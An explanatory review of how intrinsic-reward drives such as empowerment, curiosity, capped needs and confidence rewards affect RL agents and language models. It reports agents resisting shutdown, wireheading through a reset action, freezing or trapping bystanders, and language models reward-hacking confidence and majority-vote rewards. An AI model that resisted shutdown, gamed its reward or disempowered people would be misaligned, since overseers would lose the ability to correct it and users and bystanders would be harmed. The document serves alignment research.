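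Potential-based shaping would make the robot with an off switch accept shutdown, which it resisted once β exceeded 0.027 under a plain bonus. The designers would instead use β times its empowerment of 3.70 bits as a potential. Staying on then gives a reward of 0.9 × 3.70β − 3.70β = −0.37β per step, or −3.7β in total. Accepting shutdown gives a single reward of 1 − 3.7β, which is higher by exactly 1 for any β.

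But once the robot plans perfectly, the bonus makes no difference to its choices, so the robot no longer has a drive. Potential-based shaping therefore suits Drexler's approach, in which exploration helps during training and then stops mattering. The method does not help designers who want curiosity or empowerment to guide the finished system.

Most curiosity bonuses don't fit this formula, because they depend on the agent's history and not just on its current state. Forbes and colleagues extend the method by treating the bonus as a loan. Their simplest version pays the bonus as usual and takes it all back, with interest, on the last step of each game. Generalized reward matching lets the designers take it back sooner, for example after D steps:

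F′_t = F_t − γ^(−D) · F_(t−D)

With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, an agent that receives a bonus of 1 now loses 1.11 on the next step, which is equivalent to losing 1 now after discounting. If the game ends first, the agent takes any remaining deductions on the last step. At any moment, the deductions still to come depend only on the bonuses the agent has already collected, so its next action can't change them and the best policy stays the same. This argument fails if a bonus depends on the agent's future actions. Forbes and colleagues say that most empowerment bonuses do, although the off-switch robot's doesn't.

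A bonus that adds up to nothing overall can still help, because an agent takes time to learn that the bonus will later be taken back, and until then the bonus encourages it to explore. The bonus therefore helps only while the agent is still learning, before the guarantee applies.

Forbes and colleagues tested this on the small DoorKey map, with a bonus of α/n for a square that the agent had visited n times in the current game. Because the count restarts with each game, the bonus never fades over training. An agent about to reach the goal loses 1 − γ and gains α/(n + 1) if it waits a step. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the gain is larger than the loss on any square that the agent has visited three times or fewer. In this setting, agents with the plain bonus took an average of 62 steps to finish. Agents that had the bonus taken back after ten steps took 38, and they learned in about a fifth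 of the time. Agents without a bonus didn't learn the task.

In a related experiment from *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained agents to walk along a cliff to a goal. The exploration bonus from random network distillation distracted the agent so much that it never reached the goal. An agent whose total bonus was deducted at the end of each game also failed. When the researchers also subtracted the average bonus from each individual bonus, the agent did as well as one with no bonus. Both methods have the same best policy, so the failure of the first must have come from how the agent learned. Without the average subtracted, its bonuses were nearly always positive until the huge deduction at the end, which can teach an agent that the places it reaches late in a game, including the goal, are bad.

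In the 2025 study, generalized reward matching brought agents closer to the baseline in only 5 of 12 comparisons. Divergence fell from 0.99 to 0.55 for maximum entropy on RedBlueDoors, but rose from 0.42 to 0.79 for state count on the empty map. The effects on task reward also varied. On FourRooms, maximum entropy with reward matching was the only bonus that didn't lower the average reward. With matching, state-count agents learned the large DoorKey map in six runs, up from four without it, but learned RedBlueDoors in seven, down from ten. Some of these comparisons don't isolate the effect of matching, because β changed too. For state count, it was 1 without matching on both FourRooms and RedBlueDoors, but 0.05 and 0.1 with it.

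Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that the mathematical guarantee may be of little use when training is short. The guarantee also assumes that a bonus and the later deduction that cancels it keep the same relative size, which may not be true if the software rescales rewards during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists rescaling rewards and reusing old experience among the modern practices that can affect these guarantees.

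Lidayan and colleagues propose a bonus based on a total that can rise but never fall and has an upper limit, such as the number of different places an agent has visited. This total serves as the potential Φ, so the agent is rewarded when it finds a new place. Once there is nothing left to find, the bonus is −(1 − γ)Φ at every step whatever the agent does, so it no longer affects the agent's choices. They prove that agents can't settle on a policy that exploits such a bonus at the expense of the real reward, and show how to convert a curiosity bonus to this form to counter the noisy television.

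### Wrong target or unfinished learning?

The FourRooms result is still unexplained. All three bonuses lowered the task reward there, but nobody has checked whether the combined rewards favoured the extra searching. To find out, researchers could calculate the best policy for the task alone and the best policy for the task plus the bonus, using a fixed layout. If both go straight to the goal, the extra searching was a failure of learning. Maximum entropy is the easiest bonus to test, because its formula doesn't change during training. For curiosity, researchers could freeze the prediction network at the end of training and use the bonus it then produces.

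Villalobos-Arias and colleagues would also need to know how much agents differ by chance. They could measure this by comparing the ten baseline agents they have already trained, which make 45 pairs. If agents trained with a bonus diverged from baseline agents no more than a typical pair of baseline agents diverged from each other, the bonus would have had no detectable effect on where the agents went.

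Training the same agents ten times longer would be a further test. If the agents were only slow to learn, those with a bonus should eventually do the task as well as the baseline, and reward matching should make little difference by the end. If the bonus had changed the best policy, the plain-bonus agents should keep neglecting the task while the matched agents return to it. The plain-bonus and matched agents would need the same β for a fair comparison. Some of the maps should include a noisy television, because a test without one can't show whether a bonus for surprise is safe around randomness.

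The Motif result needs a different experiment, because longer training could make an agent better at finding loopholes. Researchers could plant several known flaws in a task reward and count how often agents with and without a bonus exploit them, over many runs and several wordings of the instructions. If the bonus increased exploits mainly by making agents more skilled, bringing agents to the same skill level in other ways should increase exploits just as much.

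These answers matter most for LeCun's design, because its built-in drives would remain active after training. A drive that changes the best policy would keep competing with the task, and more training would only make the system better at satisfying that drive. Small agents that stop learning after a few million frames provide little evidence about how such a system would behave.

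## Can a drive be made safe by capping it or tying it to people's interests?

Neither capping a drive nor tying it to people's interests is enough to make it safe. A cap limits what an agent can gain from the drive, and rewarding an agent for the options people have gives it a reason to help them. But in small experiments, agents with a capped reward failed at a task that would have earned them more, and assistants rewarded for one person's options often reduced someone else's. Two other proposals use the agent's own power as a safety measure, but one rewards the agent for having power and the other penalises it for gaining any.

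### Drives with an upper limit

An agent rewarded for empowerment can usually do better by getting more of it, whereas a homeostatic reward stops increasing at its set point. Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argue for giving AI systems homeostatic objectives. An animal needs food and water, but too much of either harms it, and a full stomach does not make up for thirst. They argue that an upper limit also gives the agent less reason to go to extremes. For objectives with no natural limit, such as making money, they propose diminishing returns, so that an agent with several objectives gains most by turning to whichever it has neglected.

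Standard learning methods handled limited objectives badly in Pihlakas and Pyykkö's own tests. On a small map where more food was always better, the best learners scored about 19.9, as high as a program with hand-written rules. When overeating was penalized, the hand-written program scored 8.2, while every learning agent scored between −90 and −93 on maps whose layout kept changing, about the same as an agent that moved at random. Even when the layout stayed the same, the best learner scored −73. Most learners trained for about a million steps, so longer training might help.

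Language models can also drift from a limit stated plainly in the prompt. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) told Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, to keep a level near its target while random events moved it up or down. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added, but lost 110 points for each step at which the level was 11 units too high. In another version, the model had two levels to look after. In many runs, the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps before they began to add far too much, or to look after one level and ignore the other. Each model had only ten runs of 100 steps per test, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the failures partly by reading the logs, so the results don't indicate how often current models would fail.

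### A button that resets the needs

A well-designed cap may still not protect an agent while it is learning. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this on DoorKey-8x8, the small map where an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. The agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick something up, and to open or close a door. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5, grew a little at every step, and fell when the agent did the corresponding thing. Their combined strength was

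D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

and the intrinsic reward for each step was the fall in this total, D_t − D_(t+1). The agent therefore lost reward whenever its needs grew. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

(D_0 − D_1) + (D_1 − D_2) + … + (D_(T−1) − D_T) = D_0 − D_T

D can't be negative, so the sum can't exceed D_0, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Discounting doesn't raise this limit, because each intermediate D is subtracted at one step and added back at the next with slightly less weight. High needs in the middle of an episode can therefore only lower the total.

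This cap makes the drive far weaker. Without it, the robot with an off switch refused a reward of 1 for accepting shutdown once β exceeded 0.027. If staying on could earn it at most 0.75β, it would have no reason to refuse until β exceeded 1.33.

Metoyer then changed one of the agent's seven actions, which had done nothing before, so that it reset all three needs to zero without penalty. Using it is a form of wireheading. The cap still holds because zero is an ordinary value of D, so an agent that never reaches the goal can earn no more than 0.75, however often it uses the reset.

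Reaching the goal in t steps earns 1 − 0.9t/640, or about 0.98 for a typical shortest route of 17 steps. An agent that presses the reset once and then walks to the goal collects both rewards, which total about 1.7 before discounting. Pressing it a second time just before reaching the goal sometimes earns slightly more. In all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, the best route with one or two presses was worth at least 1.46 after discounting.

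The agents almost never learned this. With the reset action, they solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second map, KeyCorridorS3R1, they solved the task in none of 20 runs with the reset action and in all 20 without it. The needs reward itself helped. In one setting, agents with only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs reward raised this to all 20, but adding the reset action as well reduced it to one.

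The agents that failed acted almost at random rather than cheating skilfully. They picked up the key in most episodes but seldom opened the door. They used the reset on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, depending on the setting, while a purely random agent would use it on 14 per cent. Even so, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum needs reward.

This is a failure of the learner, because the best policy under the combined reward solves the task. With the noisy television, watching earned more than the task once β was high enough. Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A random agent presses the reset about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which keeps its needs low and earns most of the cap. It has little left to gain from the needs reward and rarely meets the goal, so the frequent small rewards for pressing may influence training more than the rare large one. All but one of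 the 80 agents reached the goal at some point, typically within the first 27,000 of 2 million steps, but few learned to reach it reliably.

Charging the agent for each press restored the task:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 per press and solve the task in only about 3 of 20 runs. They may have stopped because the penalties for 91 presses total 9.1, far more than the 0.75 that pressing could earn.

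Agents also misused the capped reward when they had no reset action. On DoorKey, when the needs grew quickly, many agents kept picking up and dropping the key. In one set of experiments, 9 of 20 agents did this when needs grew by 1/40 per step, and 18 of 20 did when needs grew by 1/30. This reduced their reward because their other two needs stayed high. On KeyCorridorS3R1, almost all agents stopped doing this during training.

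A stronger learner should do better on these maps, since solving the task earns more reward. It would probably still press the reset once or twice per episode, as the best policy does, but here that would be harmless. Metoyer's experiments can't confirm this, because they used a single learning algorithm on two small maps and never varied how strongly it encouraged random behaviour. Penalising tampering also requires designers to know which actions count as tampering. A stronger agent may find some that nobody has penalised, and the cap would limit the reward it gained from them but not the damage it did along the way.

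Capping an agent's reward does not cap its effort. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin gains nothing from a 101st, but it could keep strengthening the bin's defences to raise the chance of success from 99.99 to 99.9999 per cent. Penalising the agent for effort may not help, because it could build a second agent without that penalty. Defenders of homeostatic designs reply that an agent should have many objectives, so that guarding the bin would soon harm the others more than it helped the first. This protects people only if the designers included an objective that guarding the bin would harm.

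### Rewarding an assistant for a person's options

Another approach is to change whose power the drive measures. Salge and Polani wanted robots to preserve human empowerment, and Cannell would have an AI increase it. Training an assistant this way requires an estimate of a person's empowerment that is quick enough to use as a reward. Researchers often use effective empowerment,

I(A_H; S)

where S is the later state of the world and A_H is what the person actually does, not everything they could do. Someone who picks one of four doors at random has 2 bits of both ordinary and effective empowerment. Someone who always takes the same door still has 2 bits of empowerment, but zero effective empowerment. An assistant rewarded for effective empowerment could therefore gain by making a person less predictable, without giving them any new options.

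*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on assistants that empower people. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues trained assistants with an estimate of human empowerment based on simulated random actions. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues introduced a way to learn effective empowerment that scales to larger problems. Such work mostly used simple grids and video games.

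Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. If the programmer's next words are easy to predict, typing them has little influence on how the program turns out. The assistant should write that part and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. The researchers had a language model estimate the probability of each next token in existing programs, then trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above 2^(−η). With η = 0.32, the threshold is 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.5, the first three have a combined probability of 0.94 and all four have 0.47, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

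One assistant trained this way succeeded more than twice as often as the strongest alternative when another language model played the programmer. In a study with 18 human programmers, 14 preferred the trained assistant to an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The programmers accepted 8.1 per cent of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the untrained one's. The trained assistant also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333.

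This is good evidence that an assistant should leave decisions to its user, but weaker evidence that it gave people more power. The training measures how predictable a person's text is, not what the person can achieve, and each participant used the assistant for only 15 minutes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real use of AI assistants, warns that optimising for short-term satisfaction may undermine long-term empowerment. One part of *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether an assistant can guide a student without giving away the answer. An assistant that completes everything predictable might do badly by this standard, because a beginner may need to practise writing routine code.

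Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment instead of the user's would become a general power-seeking agent.

### When help for one person costs another

An assistant that serves one person may get in other people's way. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using five-by-five grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, which moved once they reached it. The assistant could move boxes that blocked the way. One version earned a reward for the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps. Another inferred where the user was going and earned a reward for helping them get there.

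Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its value under an assistant that acted at random. They counted any drop as disempowerment, so their figures show how often bystanders lost influence but not how much they lost. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence: user-empowerment reward | Bystander lost influence: inferred-goal reward |
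|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user.

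Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this because it already modeled the bystander as moving at random. That protection may depend on the model being crude. An assistant that could predict exactly when the bystander would block the user might have reason to freeze the bystander.

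Using a random assistant as the baseline probably inflates some of the figures. A random assistant will sometimes move the box that traps a bystander, so an assistant that leaves the box alone counts as disempowering, even though the bystander would be just as trapped with no assistant. In other cases, such as freezing, the assistant clearly causes the disempowerment.

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. Rewarding the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each could do.

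### Counting the goals people can reach

A simple sum lets an assistant offset one person's loss with another's gain. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have designed an objective that limits such trades, first in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) and then in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). They measure a person's power by the goals the person can reach. If C(g) is the probability of reaching goal g, with later success counting for less, then power is

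I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where the sum covers all the goals the person might have. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses has four possible outcomes, each with a probability of one half if they choose that coin. The sum is then 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities in this way favours reliable options over gambles.

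The AI doesn't need to know what anyone wants, but it needs a model of how people would act to reach each possible goal. The measure therefore accounts for people's limited understanding. It avoids the objection about a machine that scrambles a person's every action, because someone who can't predict the effects of their actions can't use them to reach a goal.

To combine several people's power, the simplest version of the objective uses

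P = −log₂ (2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + …)

If two people have 2 bits of power each, P is 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, P falls to 0.68, although the total is the same. If one person had unlimited power and the other had 0 bits, P would be 0, so no gain for the first person could make up for the second person losing both bits.

Heitzig and Potham also design the AI to choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always the best one, to reduce the danger of over-optimizing an imperfect measure. They argue that such an AI would communicate clearly, follow instructions, keep commitments and accept correction, because all of these help people reach more goals.

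They also expect the AI to protect itself, which could go wrong. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in their 2025 paper that the AI might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let them pause or destroy it. If people can do more with the AI than without it, switching it off lowers their measured power. An AI that underestimated how well people would manage alone would resist shutdown more often, believing it was helping them. The case for the objective is still largely theoretical, and the 2026 paper leaves estimating it at scale to a companion paper.

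### Rewarding or restraining the agent's own power

Low empowerment can also serve as a warning signal for an agent, because an agent with few options may be unable to recover from a mistake. In *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019) gave an agent a reward for reaching a goal plus β times its empowerment. The agent could reach the goal through a narrow tunnel or through a wider one further away. It was more likely to bump into the walls of the narrow tunnel, which made its actions less effective and lowered its empowerment. As the researchers raised β, the trained agent increasingly preferred the longer, safer route.

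A large enough bonus could also stop the agent from ever reaching the goal, because reaching it ended the episode and, with it, the bonus. Zhao and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, so an agent next to the goal that waits one step loses 0.05 of a goal reward of 1 and gains β times its empowerment. If that gain exceeds 0.05, the agent does better to keep waiting until the episode ends.

*Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Rifel, 2025) proposes using empowerment as a safety filter that penalises moves into states where empowerment is low. Rifel plans to test it on a robot that picks up and places objects around no-go zones, but gives only expected results. If the penalty applied only below some minimum, the robot would have no reason to collect more options than it needed, so the filter would work like a capped drive. But a robot that is off has zero empowerment,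 so the filter would treat shutdown as the most dangerous state unless the designers made an exception for it. The filter also wouldn't protect other people, since a robot can knock a person over without losing any of its own options.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced in 2020, works in the opposite direction. The designers choose some extra goals that are not part of the task. They then penalise any action that changes how well the agent could achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing. In a simplified form, the reward is

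r = r_ext − λ · average of |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)|

Q_i(a) is how well the agent could do at extra goal i after taking action a, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. Suppose picking up a master key would raise every Q_i by 0.3 compared with doing nothing. With λ = 2, the penalty for taking the key is 0.6, so the robot will leave it alone unless taking it adds more than 0.6 to the task reward. An empowerment bonus would instead increase the robot's reward for taking the key.

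The two methods also give different results for shutdown. If a person is about to switch the robot off, doing nothing will leave it unable to achieve any of the extra goals. Attainable utility preservation would therefore penalise the robot for blocking the person, because that would be a large change from doing nothing. Under an empowerment filter, blocking the person would avoid a penalty. But if the robot has to press the switch itself, attainable utility preservation would penalise it for shutting down.

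Restraining an agent's power does not by itself protect people's power. Heitzig and Potham point out that attainable utility preservation measures possibilities from the agent's point of view. Yang and colleagues add that a bystander can lose influence over what happens even if every state remains reachable, which a measure based on reachability would miss. The penalty also applies only to changes in power, so an agent that starts with access to a company's servers incurs no penalty for keeping it.

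### A test for more capable agents

These experiments don't show whether any of the remedies would keep working as agents became more capable. Yang and colleagues varied which actions their assistants could take but not how well the assistants planned, and Metoyer used the same kind of learner throughout. A better test would vary the learner's skill, from brief training to nearly perfect planning, while keeping the world, the available actions and the reward fixed. In a small world, researchers could also calculate the best policy to find out what a perfect learner would do.

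With a capped drive, agents should solve the task more often as they improve, and use the reset no more often than the best policy does. The test world should also include ways to tamper that carry no penalty, including one that disables the penalty for other kinds of tampering. An agent should have to break something valuable to reach them. If more skilled agents broke it, the cap would have failed as a safety measure, even if they also finished the task.

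To test a drive tied to people's interests, researchers would need to score the results with a measure not used in training, because a strong learner may find ways to raise its reward without helping anyone. They could remove the assistant and count how many goals the user and bystanders could still reach on their own. Some trials should let the assistant raise its reward by misleading people or blocking its own shutdown. Tying the drive to people's interests would work if people's abilities kept rising with the assistant's skill while deception, harm to bystanders and resistance to shutdown did not increase.

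Attainable utility preservation needs a slightly different test, because designers can always increase the penalty weight λ. Researchers could find the smallest λ that stops agents at each skill level from taking power they don't need, then check whether those agents can still do their task. If the necessary λ rose with skill until the agents did nothing useful, the method would work only for less skilled agents.

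## What exploration bonuses do to language models in training

An exploration bonus can make a language model a few points more accurate at mathematics, but if the bonus stays on throughout training, the gain may vanish and the model may get worse at things the training does not cover. Rewarding a model for confidence or for agreeing with itself also helps at first, but with longer training the model tends to become confidently wrong. These results all concern skill, and none of the studies below measured whether a model does more on its own initiative after training with a bonus.

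### How a bonus enters training

Most of these bonuses belong to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. One round of a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example 16.
2. A checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0.
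3. If there is an exploration bonus, the software adds β · r_int to each reward.
4. The software compares each total r_i with the rest of the group: A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.
5. It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive A_i become more likely and answers with a negative A_i less likely.

If one answer in four is correct, it gets an A of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

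The fourth step can greatly magnify a bonus. Suppose all four answers are correct and one earns an extra 0.04 for novelty. The standard deviation is only 0.017, so the novel answer gets an A of 1.73, the same as if it were the only correct answer. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding the bonus after the fourth step.

Labs want exploration bonuses because training can only reinforce answers the model happens to write. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a correct one. Training also tends to make a model's answers more alike, which makes it less likely to find a better method.

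Training can encourage variety without an intrinsic reward. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, train a model to succeed at least once in K attempts. A correct answer earns credit only if the other K − 1 attempts all fail. If the model solves a problem with probability p, that credit averages (1 − p)^(K−1). With K = 8, it is 0.70 for a problem the model solves 5 per cent of the time and 0.008 for one it solves half the time. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, without a bonus that has to be balanced against the task.

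### A bonus for surprising answers

The game could surprise agents playing Montezuma's Revenge. But when a language model answers a maths problem, all the randomness comes from its own choices, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. Curiosity-Driven Exploration, which failed Amayuelas and colleagues' test of curiosity, therefore rewards the model for giving answers it was unlikely to give.

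Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tested this bonus on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. For an answer of T tokens, the surprise is

B = −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

A three-token answer whose tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.34. The total reward is

r + ω · min(|r|/κ, α · B)

where α scales the surprise, κ sets a cap and ω is a weight that can change during training. With κ = 4 and ω = 1, the bonus can never exceed a quarter of the task reward. If a wrong answer scores −1, surprise can raise that to −0.75 at most. Confident mistakes therefore cost the model more than hesitant ones.

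The bonus raised average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9 to 48.5 per cent. The gain in average accuracy depended on the timing of the bonus. A constant weight gave 48.2 per cent, the same as no bonus. Reducing the weight gradually gave 48.7 or 49.7, depending on the schedule, and the best result came from a strong bonus that stopped abruptly partway through training. This fits Drexler's view that exploration can be useful in training and then end.

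With the bonus, the model also stayed less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so its confidence remained informative. Under ordinary training, it gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) reports a worse case, in which ordinary training left a model more confident at critical tokens in wrong answers than in right ones.

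Visit counts worked badly because most answers landed in the same few bins when Dai and colleagues sorted them by content. They had more success with a bonus based on disagreement among 16 estimates of how well a partial answer would turn out. Used with a different training algorithm, this bonus raised average accuracy from 46.5 to 48.6 per cent. The disagreement shrank as training went on, so the bonus faded by itself.

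### Rewarding confidence and agreement

Reversing the sign of B turns a reward for surprise into a reward for confidence. This reward is attractive because nobody needs to know the right answers. It is intrinsic, since the software computes it from the model's own output, but it discourages exploration.

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for a related measure, self-certainty, which is high when the model strongly favours some tokens over others. Their method, Intuitor, used 7,500 maths problems without the answers. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a maths test rose from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent, close to the 63.6 per cent it reached when trained on the true answers. Its accuracy on a programming test rose from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent, while training on the true maths answers did not improve its programming score.

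The model also learned to exploit the confidence score when a frozen copy of the original model assigned it. After about 100 steps, it began raising its score by appending an extra problem that was already solved, and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model scored itself as it changed, and Zhao, Kang and colleagues concluded that an up-to-date scorer prevents this kind of reward hacking.

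*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares two authors with the earlier one, found that this conclusion did not hold for programming. It tested four confidence rewards, including self-certainty, and all four eventually failed. One briefly reached 16.6 per cent accuracy at step 30, above the 15.4 per cent that training with real tests reached by step 100. But by then the confidence-trained models' answers had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer, and the self-certainty model's accuracy fell to 9.3 per cent by step 200. Each reward is an average over tokens, and a model can more easily assign high confidence to every token in a short or repetitive answer. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which feeds itself a predictable sequence, is an idealised version of this failure. The comparison with Intuitor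 isn't exact, because Intuitor penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour and Jin and colleagues did not.

Rewarding agreement among samples fails in a similar way. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each maths problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. If 20 answers are 7 and 12 are 9, the model earns a reward for 7, even if the correct answer is 9. At its best, this roughly doubled the model's accuracy on held-out tests. On the hardest training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as agreement among the model's answers rose sharply. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

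*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes another model trained this way. Asked how much sugar to dissolve in a solution, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams. Asked for the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula. Although it could still do the reasoning, it had learned not to report the result, and in both cases it gave 0 as its final answer because it was rewarded for agreement and all its other samples also said 0.

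Suppose a model gives three answers to a problem with probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that a majority-vote reward pushes the first towards 100 per cent, whether or not it is correct. The early gains in performance come from problems where the most likely answer was already correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to confidence rewards and finds that performance rises and then falls across methods. The timing of the decline depends mainly on how well the original model's confidence matched its accuracy.

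Developers can stop training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to spot when performance peaks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes other safeguards, including one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but points out that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. He et al. see more promise in signals that the model can't set for itself. One is whether the model correctly predicts text that someone else wrote. Another comes from problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find, and in early tests it kept improving a model without the usual collapse.

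### Separate models for exploring and learning

A reliable checker still leaves some risks, because it checks only a small part of what a model can do. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, point out that a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn high rewards for maths. If exploration damages the model's other knowledge, the reward won't reveal or repair the damage.

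Punjwani and Goldblum tested this with a novelty bonus from random network distillation, computed from the model's internal activations. They gave the bonus only to correct answers, because giving it to all answers encouraged "novel garbage". Models trained with the bonus still did slightly worse at maths than models trained on correctness alone. They also scored lower than the original models on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions, which were outside the training. These drops were modest. Punjwani and Goldblum suspect that longer training would make them larger, but did not test this.

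Their remedy is to train two kinds of model from the same starting point. The first, an explorer, trains with the novelty bonus. The software discards its wrong, unfinished and repetitive answers and keeps the shortest remaining answer to each problem, up to 500 answers in total. The second, a student, learns to imitate these answers and then trains with a reward for correctness alone. The student can serve as the starting point for another round. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on five maths benchmarks.

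| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 43.4 | 61.1 | 28.0 |
| Correctness only | 45.6 | 62.6 | 29.6 |
| Correctness and novelty bonus | 45.1 | 62.2 | 29.2 |
| Correctness only, four times as long | 47.3 | 63.6 | 30.9 |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9 | 64.7 | 32.2 |
| Explorers and student, several rounds | 51.8 | 66.5 | 34.8 |

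The explorer's losses did not carry over to the student. When either the filtering or the final stage of training was left out, the student did slightly worse on the 2024 AIME than a model trained on correctness alone.

Adding a novelty bonus directly doesn't always hurt. Hu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B with a bonus for correct answers only, and its average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 4 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. They measured novelty against earlier answers to the same problem and added the bonus after the group comparison. Either choice could explain why they saw gains where Punjwani and Goldblum saw losses. Punjwani and Goldblum also trained without a penalty for drifting from the original model, and such a penalty might have limited those losses. However, Hu and colleagues' benchmarks would not have shown damage outside maths.

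### A reward for learning about the user

In conversation, a model does have something outside itself to be curious about. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a model to teach simulated students, each of whom preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After every turn, a second model estimated the probability p that the student had each preference. The teacher earned

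r_int = p_(t+1)(u*) − p_t(u*)

where u* is the student's true preference. A question that raised p(u*) from 0.5 to 0.8 earned 0.3. The teacher learned to ask about the student's preference in its first turn. A language model acting as judge found its lessons better personalised than those of a teacher without the bonus in 75 per cent of comparisons, though it preferred their overall quality in only 40 per cent. A version that used the logarithm of p won 74 per cent on personalisation and 57.5 per cent on quality.

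Wan and colleagues cite the guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. That guarantee requires the reward to cancel the final estimate when the conversation ends, and their formulas don't do this. With their weight of 9, going from a coin-toss guess to certainty adds 4.5 to the reward. The teacher is therefore rewarded for learning about the student even if this doesn't improve the lesson.

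Two variants had worse side effects. One rewarded the accuracy of the current estimate at every turn, and the teacher learned to drag conversations out. The other rewarded certainty, whether or not the estimate was right, and the teacher pushed the estimate towards one type of student. It insisted on hands-on activities even when a student asked for stories, which Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior". The teacher without a bonus did something similar, because its task reward did not depend on individual preferences.

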